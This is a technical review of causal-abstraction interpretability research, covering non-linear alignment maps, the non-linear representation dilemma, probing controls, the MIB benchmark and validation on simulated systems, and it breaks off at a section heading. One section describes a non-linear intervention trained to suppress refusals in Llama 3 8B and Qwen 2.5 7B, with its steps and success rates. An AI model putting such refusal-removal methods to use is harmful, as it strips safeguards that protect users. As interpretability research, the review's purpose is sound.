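|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), from 11 + 2 into 13 + 8 | 11 | 19 |
| (1, 2), from 13 + 8 into 11 + 2 | 23 | 15 |

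Each map gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on the same network. The network has to solve the task because the one remaining case swaps a coordinate of 13 + 8 with itself. This leaves (1, 1), the ordinary activation, so the network has to output 21 without help.

The map itself performs nearly all the computation. It identifies both inputs, computes the algorithm's output, and selects an activation that produces that output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network and the algorithm. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. A linear map is more constrained because its values on a limited number of independent activations determine its values everywhere else.

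### Three kinds of map on the equality task

To find out whether gradient descent can learn such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and assigns the most useful ones to each variable. The orthogonal map is the rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses. The non-linear map is a *reversible residual network*, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits a vector into two halves, *a* and *b*, and computes

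$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

Here *F* and *G* are small neural networks. They can be any functions at all, because going backwards only requires subtraction:

$$b = b' - G(a'), \qquad a = a' - F(b)$$

For example, let *F*(*b*) = *b*² and *G*(*a*) = 3*a*. Starting from *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the layer gives *a*′ = 5 and *b*′ = 17. Subtracting *G*(5) = 15 from 17 recovers *b* = 2, and subtracting *F*(2) = 4 from 5 then recovers *a* = 1. Adding more layers or making them wider makes the map more flexible.

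The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. The maps were trained on 1.28 million interventions, and IIA was measured on 10,000 new ones. The orthogonal map reproduced the pattern that DAS had found, in which the equalities are easy to locate in the first layer and much harder to locate in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The network may still combine the two equalities into an answer after the first layer, as the original result suggested. A sufficiently flexible map could recover the equalities from whatever traces remain in later layers, so the RevNet's score doesn't show where the network uses them.

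In earlier tests of DAS, rotations couldn't raise the IIA in small untrained networks, but RevNets can. On a 16-neuron network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network doesn't solve the task and the inputs are vectors of real numbers.

For one hypothesis, in which the variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. The cause seems to be the RevNet's limited capacity. It could memorise 1,000 training interventions, reaching over 99% IIA on them, but it could not fit 1.28 million, where training IIA stayed below 55%.

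The information about the object was still in the network, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But the network had pushed together inputs that agree on both equalities. The closest two inputs that agreed were about half as far apart as the closest two that didn't, and by the third layer their activations were about 1/45 as far apart. A map that needs to tell such inputs apart has to magnify tiny differences. A trained network can therefore limit what a map of finite size finds, but a score near chance doesn't show that information is missing.

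### Two rival algorithms in one network

In the experiments so far, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the trained network used. Sutter and colleagues therefore built networks for which they did know. The task was to compute

$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c)$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* record whether each of three pairs of objects matches. By the distributive law of logic, this always equals "*b* and (*a* or *c*)". One algorithm stores "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*" as its variables. The other stores "*b*" and "*a* or *c*".

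The algorithms agree on every ordinary input but not under intervention. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are all false in the base, and only *a* and *b* are true in the source. Importing "*a* and *b*" makes the answer true, but importing "*b*" leaves it false because "*a* or *c*" is still false in the base.

The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer and another to store those of the second. They then tested both networks for both algorithms:

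| Variables the network learned to store | Map | IIA for those variables | IIA for the rival variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*a* and *b*", "*b* and *c*" | Orthogonal | About 100% | About 75% |
| "*a* and *b*", "*b* and *c*" | RevNet | About 100% | Almost as high |
| "*b*", "*a* or *c*" | Orthogonal | About 100% | About 65% |
| "*b*", "*a* or *c*" | RevNet | About 100% | About 100% |

The orthogonal map identified the right algorithm in both networks, while the RevNet could hardly distinguish the algorithms. This is a more serious problem for unrestricted maps than their success on random networks, because researchers can avoid untrained networks but usually use the method to choose between rival accounts of a trained one.

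### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect object task with Pythia language models of 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The hypothesised algorithm has one binary variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Importing the other value should make the model choose the other name. They intervened on half of the map's coordinates at the middle layer and compared only the two names in the prompt when scoring.

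Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. IIA was perfect at every size with random weights, but it was lower after training in the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' activations may concentrate in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

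These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. IIA is measured on swaps between prompts, where the map can supply an answer that the model couldn't have produced, although no map can correct a wrong answer on an ordinary prompt. If the model fails the task, the abstraction is therefore imperfect even when IIA is perfect. When IIA exceeds the model's own accuracy, the map may have learned part of the task. IIA also exceeded accuracy with some orthogonal maps.

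The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. The orthogonal map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was close to 100% at the end.

A low score can also mean that the map was poorly trained. In one run on an untrained model, the map's loss hardly changed for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly after about 6,000. A researcher who stops training the map too early could therefore wrongly conclude that the variable isn't there. The researchers also couldn't align the algorithm with one of five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random starting point, even though that version had learned the task. They suspect that they hadn't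 tuned the map's training well enough.

### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they will find variables that the network doesn't use, and a high IIA no longer supports a hypothesis.

Linear maps can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, and unrestricted non-linear maps can score well even when the network doesn't use the variables. Linear methods failed on Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks, which encode position by magnitude. The two problems can be hard to tell apart, as in the distributive law task. During training, the linear IIA for one algorithm rose in the later layers and then fell, while the RevNet's stayed nearly perfect. The network may have moved the variables into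 a non-linear code, as Sutter and colleagues suggest, or it may have stopped using them. The orthogonal map can't detect a non-linear code, and the RevNet would probably have scored well in either case.

The more often language models use non-linear codes, the more a restriction to linear maps will miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. It also described a similar disagreement in neuroscience, where researchers commonly use linear regression to relate brain activity to computational models. Some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, others unnecessarily restrictive.

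Philosophers of mind have faced a version of this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton if an observer may pair the system's states with the automaton's states in any way. A natural response is to restrict which pairings count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* likewise ties the problem to which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. Requiring interchange interventions is one such restriction, but the theorem already assumes it, so researchers would need an additional restriction.

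Researchers usually choose linear maps, but these don't completely remove the danger, since they produced the parasite features described in the equality section. In that later work, Sutter and colleagues describe a trade-off between expressivity and identifiability, where a map that can find more real variables can also build more false ones. They still recommend trying more expressive maps on hard tasks when rotations fail, as long as researchers check the results for spurious pathways.

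### The earlier debate about probes

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy is not conclusive evidence that the model represents the property, because a powerful probe may compute the property itself from raw information about the words, or memorise which words have it. But a weak probe may miss a property that the model stores in a complicated form.

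Sutter and colleagues recall several proposed remedies, none of which settled the debate. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures how well a probe can memorise. In a control task, researchers assign each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe predicts the random labels well, its accuracy on the real property reveals little about the model. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) reports the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines complexity and accuracy into one number by counting the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help. Other researchers tried probes that learn without labels.

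Choosing how complex to make an alignment map raises the same problem as choosing how complex to make a probe. A probe only reads activations, so it can find information that the model never uses. Interchange interventions were meant to avoid this by also testing the effect on the output. But an alignment map both reads and writes activations, so a flexible map can read any information that is present and then write whatever activation produces the desired answer.

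### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' main experiments with Pythia used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could occur in both. With separate sets of names, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

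This is the paper's best evidence that flexible maps can reveal something about a model. It also makes the perfect scores on random language models less worrying, since they seem to depend on names the map had seen. But the same test doesn't identify the random network as random on the equality task. The objects in that task were random vectors, so every test example was new to the map, and IIA still exceeded 80%. This is probably because equality follows one rule for all vectors, which a RevNet can partly learn. In an untrained language model, each name has an arbitrary vector and there is no such rule, so the map has to learn the names one by one.

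A good test set therefore has to differ from the training set in a way that a map couldn't handle by learning the task. Which differences qualify depends on the task, and even a demanding test covers only the inputs in it. In a LessWrong discussion of a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability, a commenter describes building a counterexample by taking a model for which an abstraction holds on some set of inputs and changing the model's output on one input outside that set. The abstraction still passes every test on the original inputs but fails when the changed input is included. For example, a network might add all two-digit numbers with a carry and treat longer numbers differently. The commenter concludes that researchers need explicit assumptions to rule such cases out.

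### Penalising complex maps

Another option is to prefer simple maps. The Pythia results suggest this could work, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the model learned the task. Before the model had learned anything, only deep RevNets aligned it with the algorithm, but later a single RevNet layer was enough. The size of the smallest sufficient map distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, although the eight-layer map's IIA did not.

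The difficulty is to decide how much accuracy an extra layer is worth. Suppose a researcher scores maps by

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{IIA} - \lambda \times \text{number of RevNet layers}$$

and an orthogonal map, with no RevNet layers, reaches 90% while an eight-layer RevNet reaches 100% (invented numbers). The RevNet wins if *λ* is below 0.0125 and loses if it is above. Nothing in the theory of causal abstraction fixes *λ*. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity avoids choosing a value, but readers then have to make the same judgement themselves.

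The number of layers in a RevNet is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. A RevNet may have difficulty decoding a code that the network's own later layers use easily, and a simple map can find a false variable. For example, the map that made gender control verb number needed only a linear function of two coordinates. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust the orthogonal map on Pythia because its score followed the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally.

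### Comparing with untrained networks

Researchers can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and compare its score with the trained network's. For the orthogonal map on small networks, this comparison supports the original findings. When the map is a flexible RevNet, trained Pythia models score no higher than their random copies, and the two smallest score lower.

An untrained transformer can be a hard baseline to beat because it keeps every prompt distinct, so a map can still use all the information needed for the task. If a map scores equally well on trained and untrained networks, its success doesn't depend on anything the network learned. The trained network could still use the variable, but the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

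A higher score on the trained network is also only partial evidence, because it shows that learning made the variable easier to find, not that the network uses that variable instead of a related one. In the distributive law experiment, a researcher couldn't have learned which of the two algorithms a network used by comparing it with one that had random weights. To find that out, a researcher needs to train the same map on rival hypotheses, including false ones, as with the carries of other sizes in the parasite feature experiments. This is the causal counterpart of a control task. According to Sutter and colleagues, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control to causal methods.

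### Fixing the blocks in advance

All these checks evaluate a map after training. Another approach is to determine independently which coordinates belong together, which leaves the map less freedom. *Identifiability* theory is the study of when data determine a representation uniquely, apart from changes that don't matter. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, apply it to representations made of *blocks*, groups of coordinates that each hold one concept. Under suitable assumptions, some methods provably recover each block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates and the order of the blocks undetermined.

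They ask which changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. The answer is exactly those of the form

$$T = \sigma \circ D, \qquad D = (D^{(1)}, \dots, D^{(B)})$$

Each *D*<sup>(b)</sup> is an invertible, arbitrarily non-linear function that acts only within block *b*. The permutation *σ* then moves coordinates to new positions, and the record of which coordinates belong to which concept moves with them. Any other invertible change breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

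Their example has two coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1 and each a block of its own. Let *y*₁ be 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 if they are the same, and let *y*₂ = *x*₂. The new pair contains the same information as the old one. But setting *x*₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of *y*₂ into *y*₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Reading *x*₁ also requires both new coordinates, so the two concepts no longer occupy separate blocks.

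Zaghw and colleagues' theorem helps locate the source of the problem, though it isn't a reply to the dilemma. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof mixes everything, because each of its coordinates identifies the entire input. A map that stays within fixed blocks can't do this. Swapping a whole block gives the same result whichever coordinates describe its interior, so the map doesn't affect the IIA. Unrestricted maps are therefore dangerous because they can mix information across blocks, while non-linearity within a block is harmless.

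In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues tested whether an intervention on a block keeps its effect in another representation. They generated data from two pairs of numbers and trained autoencoders with two blocks of two coordinates each. One autoencoder served as the reference. Of ten others, they kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately. They edited a block in the reference to change one number, and used a fitted map to transfer the edit to the other four autoencoders.

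Many values of a block correspond to the same value of the number, so the researchers chose the one closest to the block's current value. They compared the decoded result with data in which only the intended number had changed. The normalised squared error was at most 0.012 after transfer, compared with about 0.008 when the same models reconstructed their inputs, so the transferred edits had nearly the intended effect.

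The conditions were favourable because the autoencoders' structure matched how the data was generated, and labelled examples showed which block held which number. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are already known and exact. Zaghw and colleagues leave open how to recover them from data and whether the transfer works in real neural networks. For a language model, a researcher would first need evidence for the blocks that doesn't come from the same search for high IIA.

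## Non-linear interventions in trained language models

Researchers have also applied non-linear maps to trained language models, either to control them or to explain them. An edit meant for control only has to change the output as intended, but one meant for explanation must also act on a variable that the model uses without intervention. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues separate these aims by giving every feature an input side (which inputs produce which value) and an output side (what each value does to the output). They argue that a feature must behave correctly under intervention to be faithful to the model, but that this isn't enough.

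### Editing through an invertible map

The usual way to steer a language model is to add a multiple *α* of a fixed direction *v* to an activation *h*. If *W* is a rotation that makes *v* the first axis, this is the same as changing one coordinate:

$$h + \alpha v = W^{-1}(Wh + \alpha e_1)$$

Here *e*₁ is the first axis. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) replaces *W* with an invertible non-linear function *f* and trains *f* using interchange interventions.

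1. Run the model on two contrasting inputs, a base and a source, and save the activation at one chosen layer and token.
2. Apply *f* to both activations.
3. Replace the first coordinate of the base's result with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse of *f* and let the model continue from the new activation.

In symbols,

$$h_{\text{new}} = f^{-1}\big(f(h_{\text{base}}) + \alpha e_1\big), \qquad \alpha = f(h_{\text{source}})_1 - f(h_{\text{base}})_1$$

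Every edit through a linear map moves the activation along the same line, and only the distance varies, whereas with a non-linear *f* the direction can also depend on where the activation starts. Editing one coordinate of a non-linear *f* can therefore produce changes that moving along a single fixed direction cannot.

Kim builds *f* from two blocks of the form *y* = *x* + *g*(*x*), where *g* is a small neural network. Training constrains *g* so that a change in *x* changes *g*(*x*) by at most 0.6 times as much. This makes each block invertible, because starting with *x* = *y* and repeatedly replacing *x* with *y* − *g*(*x*) converges to the original input. For example, if *g*(*x*) = 0.5*x* and *y* = 3, the successive values 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875 approach the correct answer, 2.

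The experiments cover one feature, whether the model refuses a request, in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. No particular word marks a refusal, so the training loss can't reward one. Kim instead finds later points in the network where refused and answered requests have clearly different activations. Training pushes the activations at those points towards their average for answered requests and stops pushing once they reach it. After training, the method no longer needs a source input because it sets the coordinate to its average over answered training requests.

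An automated judge scored the edited models from 0 to 1 on how fully they answered 313 requests. The non-linear edit scored 0.813 on Llama and 0.760 on Qwen, similar to the scores of established linear methods. It changed one activation per request, while the linear methods changed hundreds or tens of thousands. On Llama, the total size of the edits was 3.5 for the non-linear method and between 1,812 and 2,899 for the linear ones.

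The totals mostly reflect the number of edits, though Kim takes them as a sign that the non-linear edit captures the feature more precisely. The non-linear edit was no smaller than those of two of the four linear methods, which moved each activation by about 3.2 on average. The other two linear methods made far smaller edits, of 0.03 to 0.05, at many more points.

### Checks on the refusal map

Kim compared the non-linear map with two linear alternatives:

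| Edit | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear map, one activation | 0.813 | 0.760 |
| Linear map with the same training, one activation | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| Linear edits at all the later points used in training | 0.689 | 0.415 |

The second row shows that the method needs non-linearity to work with a single edit. The third row shows that the map does more than shift the activations that its training loss measures. Kim also trained maps at other layers, which had little effect in early layers, worked best in the middle and became less effective later, so the method can't produce a successful edit at every layer.

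Kim concludes that a non-linear feature in the middle layers governs refusal. The evidence that the intervention controls refusal is good, particularly since the test requests came from a different collection than the training requests. The evidence that the feature is non-linear is weaker, because linear edits at many points worked about as well. The model's representation of refusal could therefore be linear but spread across layers and tokens. The layer pattern could also arise if the map creates the variable itself, since this requires a layer with enough information about the request and enough influence on the answer, and both may be most available in the middle.

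None of these checks uses an untrained network or a deliberately false feature, the baselines recommended in the previous section. Kim also tested only one value of the coordinate. If the coordinate represented refusal, setting it to the value it takes on refused requests should make the model refuse ordinary requests.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A non-linear map may work better than a fixed direction even when there is no curved feature, because the most effective direction can differ between texts. Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how much it differs in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*.

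They describe a concept by a set of words that express it, and ask how an edit *v* changes the total probability *P* of those words. Let *r* be 1 for each word in the set and 0 for every other word. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, a small edit changes the logits by about *Jv*. Turning logits into probabilities then gives

$$\Delta P \approx \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

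The covariance, standard deviations and correlation are computed over the words in the vocabulary, each weighted by its current probability. Shafran and Geva name the three factors as follows.

- **Capacity**, *σ*<sub>p</sub>(*Jv*), measures how strongly the edit changes the output in any way.
- **Responsiveness**, *σ*<sub>p</sub>(*r*), measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)), so it is largest when *P* is one half and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or nearly certain.
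- **Alignment**, Corr<sub>p</sub>(*r*, *Jv*), measures whether the edit favours the concept's words over others.

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.2, "blue" 0.5 and "red" 0.3. The responsiveness for "green" is √(0.2 · 0.8) = 0.4. An edit that raises only the logit of "green" by 0.1 has a capacity of 0.04 and an alignment of 1, so it raises the probability of "green" by about 0.04 · 0.4 · 1 = 0.016. An edit that raises only the logit of "blue" by 0.1 has a higher capacity, 0.05, but an alignment of −0.5, so it lowers the probability of "green" by about 0.01.

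Shafran and Geva compared three kinds of direction for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at five depths from about 20% to 95% of the way through each network. The first is the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without the concept, the second is the direction a linear probe learns, and the third is random. All three are one-dimensional, so the study doesn't test whether larger mediators work better, although its title refers to latent structures in general.

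The median capacity of the difference directions was 90.4% higher than that of random directions. For probes, it was only 37.6% higher. Each context also has its own small set of directions that affect the output much. To count them, Shafran and Geva used the eigenvalues *λ*<sub>i</sub> of a matrix that measures sensitivity in every direction:

$$\text{effective number of directions} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

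Four directions with sensitivities of 4, 4, 0 and 0 give 64/32 = 2. In the real models, the median was between 23 and 47, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in later ones.

The most effective direction for a concept also changed with the context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. One text's best direction, when used in a second text, achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

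Responsiveness limits edits whichever direction is chosen. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an edit added went to words already among the model's 2.5% most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern.

Shafran and Geva then applied the difference directions to 16,000 ordinary texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect on the concept by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the effect negative. In one example, they applied a direction for "green" to the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final token had the highest capacity, but editing at the earlier word "green" had a first-order effect 3.2 times as large, because alignment was 0.88 there and only 0.14 at the final token.

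They used these results to improve linear probes by restricting each concept's probe to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for that concept. Median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while the probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Directions that affect the output therefore contain most of the information an ordinary probe needs to detect a concept.

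All three factors describe what would happen if someone moved the activation, but they don't measure whether ordinary inputs move it that way. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, for example, ordinary inputs never move the dormant unit, yet moving it changes the output more than moving the unit that carries the signal. A high score on the three factors is therefore a good reason to expect a direction to control the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

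### What the benchmark tests

Interchange interventions on a stated variable are a stricter test, because the researcher has to predict each result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark for such tests. In its causal-variable track, participants submit a featurizer (an alignment map), its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable. They can also submit a rule for choosing which token to edit.

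The multiple-choice tasks illustrate how the benchmark separates variables. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source, and the two questions use different letters. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer with the base's fourth letter, while copying the answer letter should make it answer with the source's letter.

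The RAVEL task tests selectivity using facts about cities. If a researcher imports Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still output French as the language spoken there. Half the tests cover the imported attribute and half cover another one, so a method that copies everything about Tokyo fails about half of them.

The benchmark keeps only the examples that the model answers correctly without intervention. The baseline methods search a few token positions in each layer and keep the best. Mueller and colleagues then report the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) across layers and sets of source inputs, along with the best layer's score. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best layer in parentheses:

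| Variable | Full vector | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: answer | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Science questions: position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Colour questions: answer | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Colour questions: position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
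| City: continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| City: country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| City: language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Addition: carry | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. The benchmark learns a mask to select the useful principal components, neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the directions themselves to match the hypothesis, so its lead is not surprising. More notably, sparse autoencoder features usually did no better than neurons.

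We learn little from the full vector's perfect scores on the answer variable, because copying the whole activation also copies the answer, as copying a full layer does. The full vector scores much worse on position because it copies position and answer together.

The benchmark also revisits the four S-inhibition heads of the indirect object circuit, which carry both a position and a name. When Mueller and colleagues assigned whole heads to each variable, the best split gave three heads to position and one to the name. The error in predicting the logit difference was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS subspaces within the heads lowered these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads are therefore useful units, but they don't quite line up with the variables.

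Results are weakest for the carry. DAS reached only 31% on Gemma-2-2B, which splits numbers into digits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly. The second possibility makes the carry a natural test for non-linear featurizers.

### Non-linear training in the shared task

One team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task that Arad and colleagues describe. It submitted two variants of DAS. The *non-linear featurizer* passes the features through a small MLP during training:

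$$\hat{x} = \tanh\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x)\big)$$

GeLU and tanh are fixed non-linear functions, and training sets the matrices *W*<sub>u</sub> and *W*<sub>d</sub>. The *orthogonal non-linear projection* drops the MLP and keeps only the tanh. The table shows every score the team reported alongside the corresponding DAS baseline:

| Model and variable | DAS | Orthogonal projection | Non-linear featurizer |
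|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, city's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama, city's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama, city's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Llama, colour questions: answer | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Llama, colour questions: position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Qwen, colour questions: answer | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
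| Qwen, colour questions: position | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

Arad and colleagues describe significant gains across tasks and models. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points on city facts but by no more than 4 on colour questions, and the carry score didn't improve. The two methods performed almost equally, so the MLP's extra flexibility added little.

It is also unclear how non-linear the tested mediators were. The non-linear featurizer uses its MLP only in training, so the interventions that the benchmark scores don't involve it. The improvement may come from a better way of training the subspace. Mueller and colleagues hadn't tuned their DAS baseline exhaustively, so better training could improve on it even if the model has no non-linear variable.

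The benchmark has some protection against maps that memorise. Its private test set for the indirect object task contains names that participants haven't seen, and the questions about other attributes detect maps that change too much. But the track doesn't require participants to run the same method on an untrained model or on a false variable. A featurizer could therefore score well by computing the variable itself, and Arad and colleagues say the field needs more controls to rule this out.

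Averaging over layers could even favour such a featurizer. On the equality task, the RevNet scored nearly 100% in every layer, while DAS did so only in the first, so the RevNet would have the higher average.

### Finding a variable and writing to it

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) test explanation and control separately. Their mediators are multidimensional subspaces. They use only linear maps because a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence about the model.

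The method replaces the high-level algorithm with a short declaration, in which the researcher lists the possible answers and states how an intervention should change the model's preferences among them. For the position variable, the list contains the four option letters in order, and the rule is to replace the model's preferences on the base input with its preferences on the source input. The targets come from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the source's four options 6%, 82%, 6% and 6%, training optimizes for a subspace that, when exchanged, gives the base's options the same probabilities.

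On the benchmark's science questions, this method reached an average IIA of 97% for the answer in Llama, versus 88% for the published DAS baseline. But the two methods performed about equally when given equal data and training. A linear method can thus gain 9 points over the published baseline mainly through better training, so the shared task's gains aren't strong evidence for non-linearity either. On city facts, where those gains were largest, Muratore and Mathis's method did worse than DAS. They also tested random subspaces as a floor, which scored 26% for the carry in Gemma, only 5 points below DAS.

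The choice of training answers also affected how closely the subspace followed the model when the model was wrong. Gemma answered about a fifth of the science questions wrongly. When the source was one of these, exchanging the subspace reproduced the model's wrong answer in 85.9% of cases if training had used the model's probabilities, but in only 72.1% if it had used the correct answers. The benchmark excludes the model's mistakes, and on its measure the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher (71.45% compared with 70.03%). The benchmark can therefore give a higher score to a subspace that follows the model less closely.

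Muratore and Mathis found a position subspace using questions with lettered options, then tested it on questions with numbered options. Copying the subspace's value from a numbered question into a lettered one transferred the position 92% to 96% of the time. Copying in the other direction worked only 45% to 49% of the time, although the model answered 95% of numbered questions correctly. The subspace holds a position in both cases, but the model seems to rely on another mechanism as well when the options are numbered. Subspaces found with DAS showed the same pattern.

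For control, a second learned component writes a requested answer into the subspace without a source prompt. If *q* is the model's current distribution over the listed answers and *q*\* the requested one, the edit is

$$\zeta = G\,\big[\mathrm{lo}(q^*) - \mathrm{lo}(q)\big]$$

where lo converts probabilities to log-odds and *G* is a learned matrix. The edit is zero if the model already gives the requested distribution. Muratore and Mathis also cap its size using the changes that ordinary interchange interventions make, which reduces the risk of off-distribution activations.

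Training the subspace and the controller together on Gemma led the model to give the requested answer to 94.8% of colour questions. The same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a DAS subspace, 83.9% in a subspace of principal components, which was not trained to represent the position, and 34.2% in a random subspace. Successful control therefore rules out most random subspaces but doesn't favour the DAS subspace, which was trained to hold the variable, over the principal components.

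For the carry, the controller produced the requested answer 63.7% of the time, while copying the subspace from a source prompt did so 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. The controller could influence the sum through this subspace even though the interchange test gave almost no evidence that the subspace represented the carry.

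## Testing the metrics on systems whose variables are known

A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), like the one for the carry in Gemma-2-2B, could mean either that the model lacks the variable or that the search missed it. High scores are just as hard to judge, as parasite features show. Nobody knows the true variables of a language model, so researchers need to test their metrics on systems whose variables they know. If a metric doesn't distinguish right explanations from wrong ones on those systems, they have little reason to trust it on Gemma.

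In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience's standard tools to a microprocessor and failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties, even though they could observe every part. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) cites that failure as one motivation for its benchmark of ten systems with accepted explanations.

### Ten systems with known explanations

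Each system in the benchmark has a detailed simulation, a simple model of it and a hand-made translation between the two. The researchers created incorrect versions by changing the simulation, the model or the translation. The table gives one example for each system.

| Detailed simulation | Simple model | One incorrect version |
|---|---|---|
| 128 gas particles | Gas law for pressure, volume and temperature | Density too high for the law |
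| Individual predators and prey | Equations for the two population sizes | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Particles diffusing along a line | One-dimensional heat equation | Diffusion rate of zero |
| Vibrating lattice | Two-dimensional heat equation | Diffusion rate ten times too high |
| Magnet with atoms that can move | Magnet on a rigid grid | Coupling between atoms twice too strong |
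| Small transformer that ranks numbers | The ranking program | Reversed ranking |
| Gene network across six cells | One signal switches on one target | Target placed in cells that aren't neighbours |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on whole numbers | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| Transistor voltages in a half-adder | Logic gates | "Or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| Transistors of the 6502 processor | Its gates or its instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

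In the simulated gas, the same macro-variables can work under some conditions but not others. Many arrangements of particles have the same temperature and pressure. At low density, the ideal gas law predicts the simulated pressure with an error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error grows with density because the particles interact more often. The Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction, stays accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law, but both fail above a density of about 0.45 (in the simulation's units).

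### Which metrics told them apart

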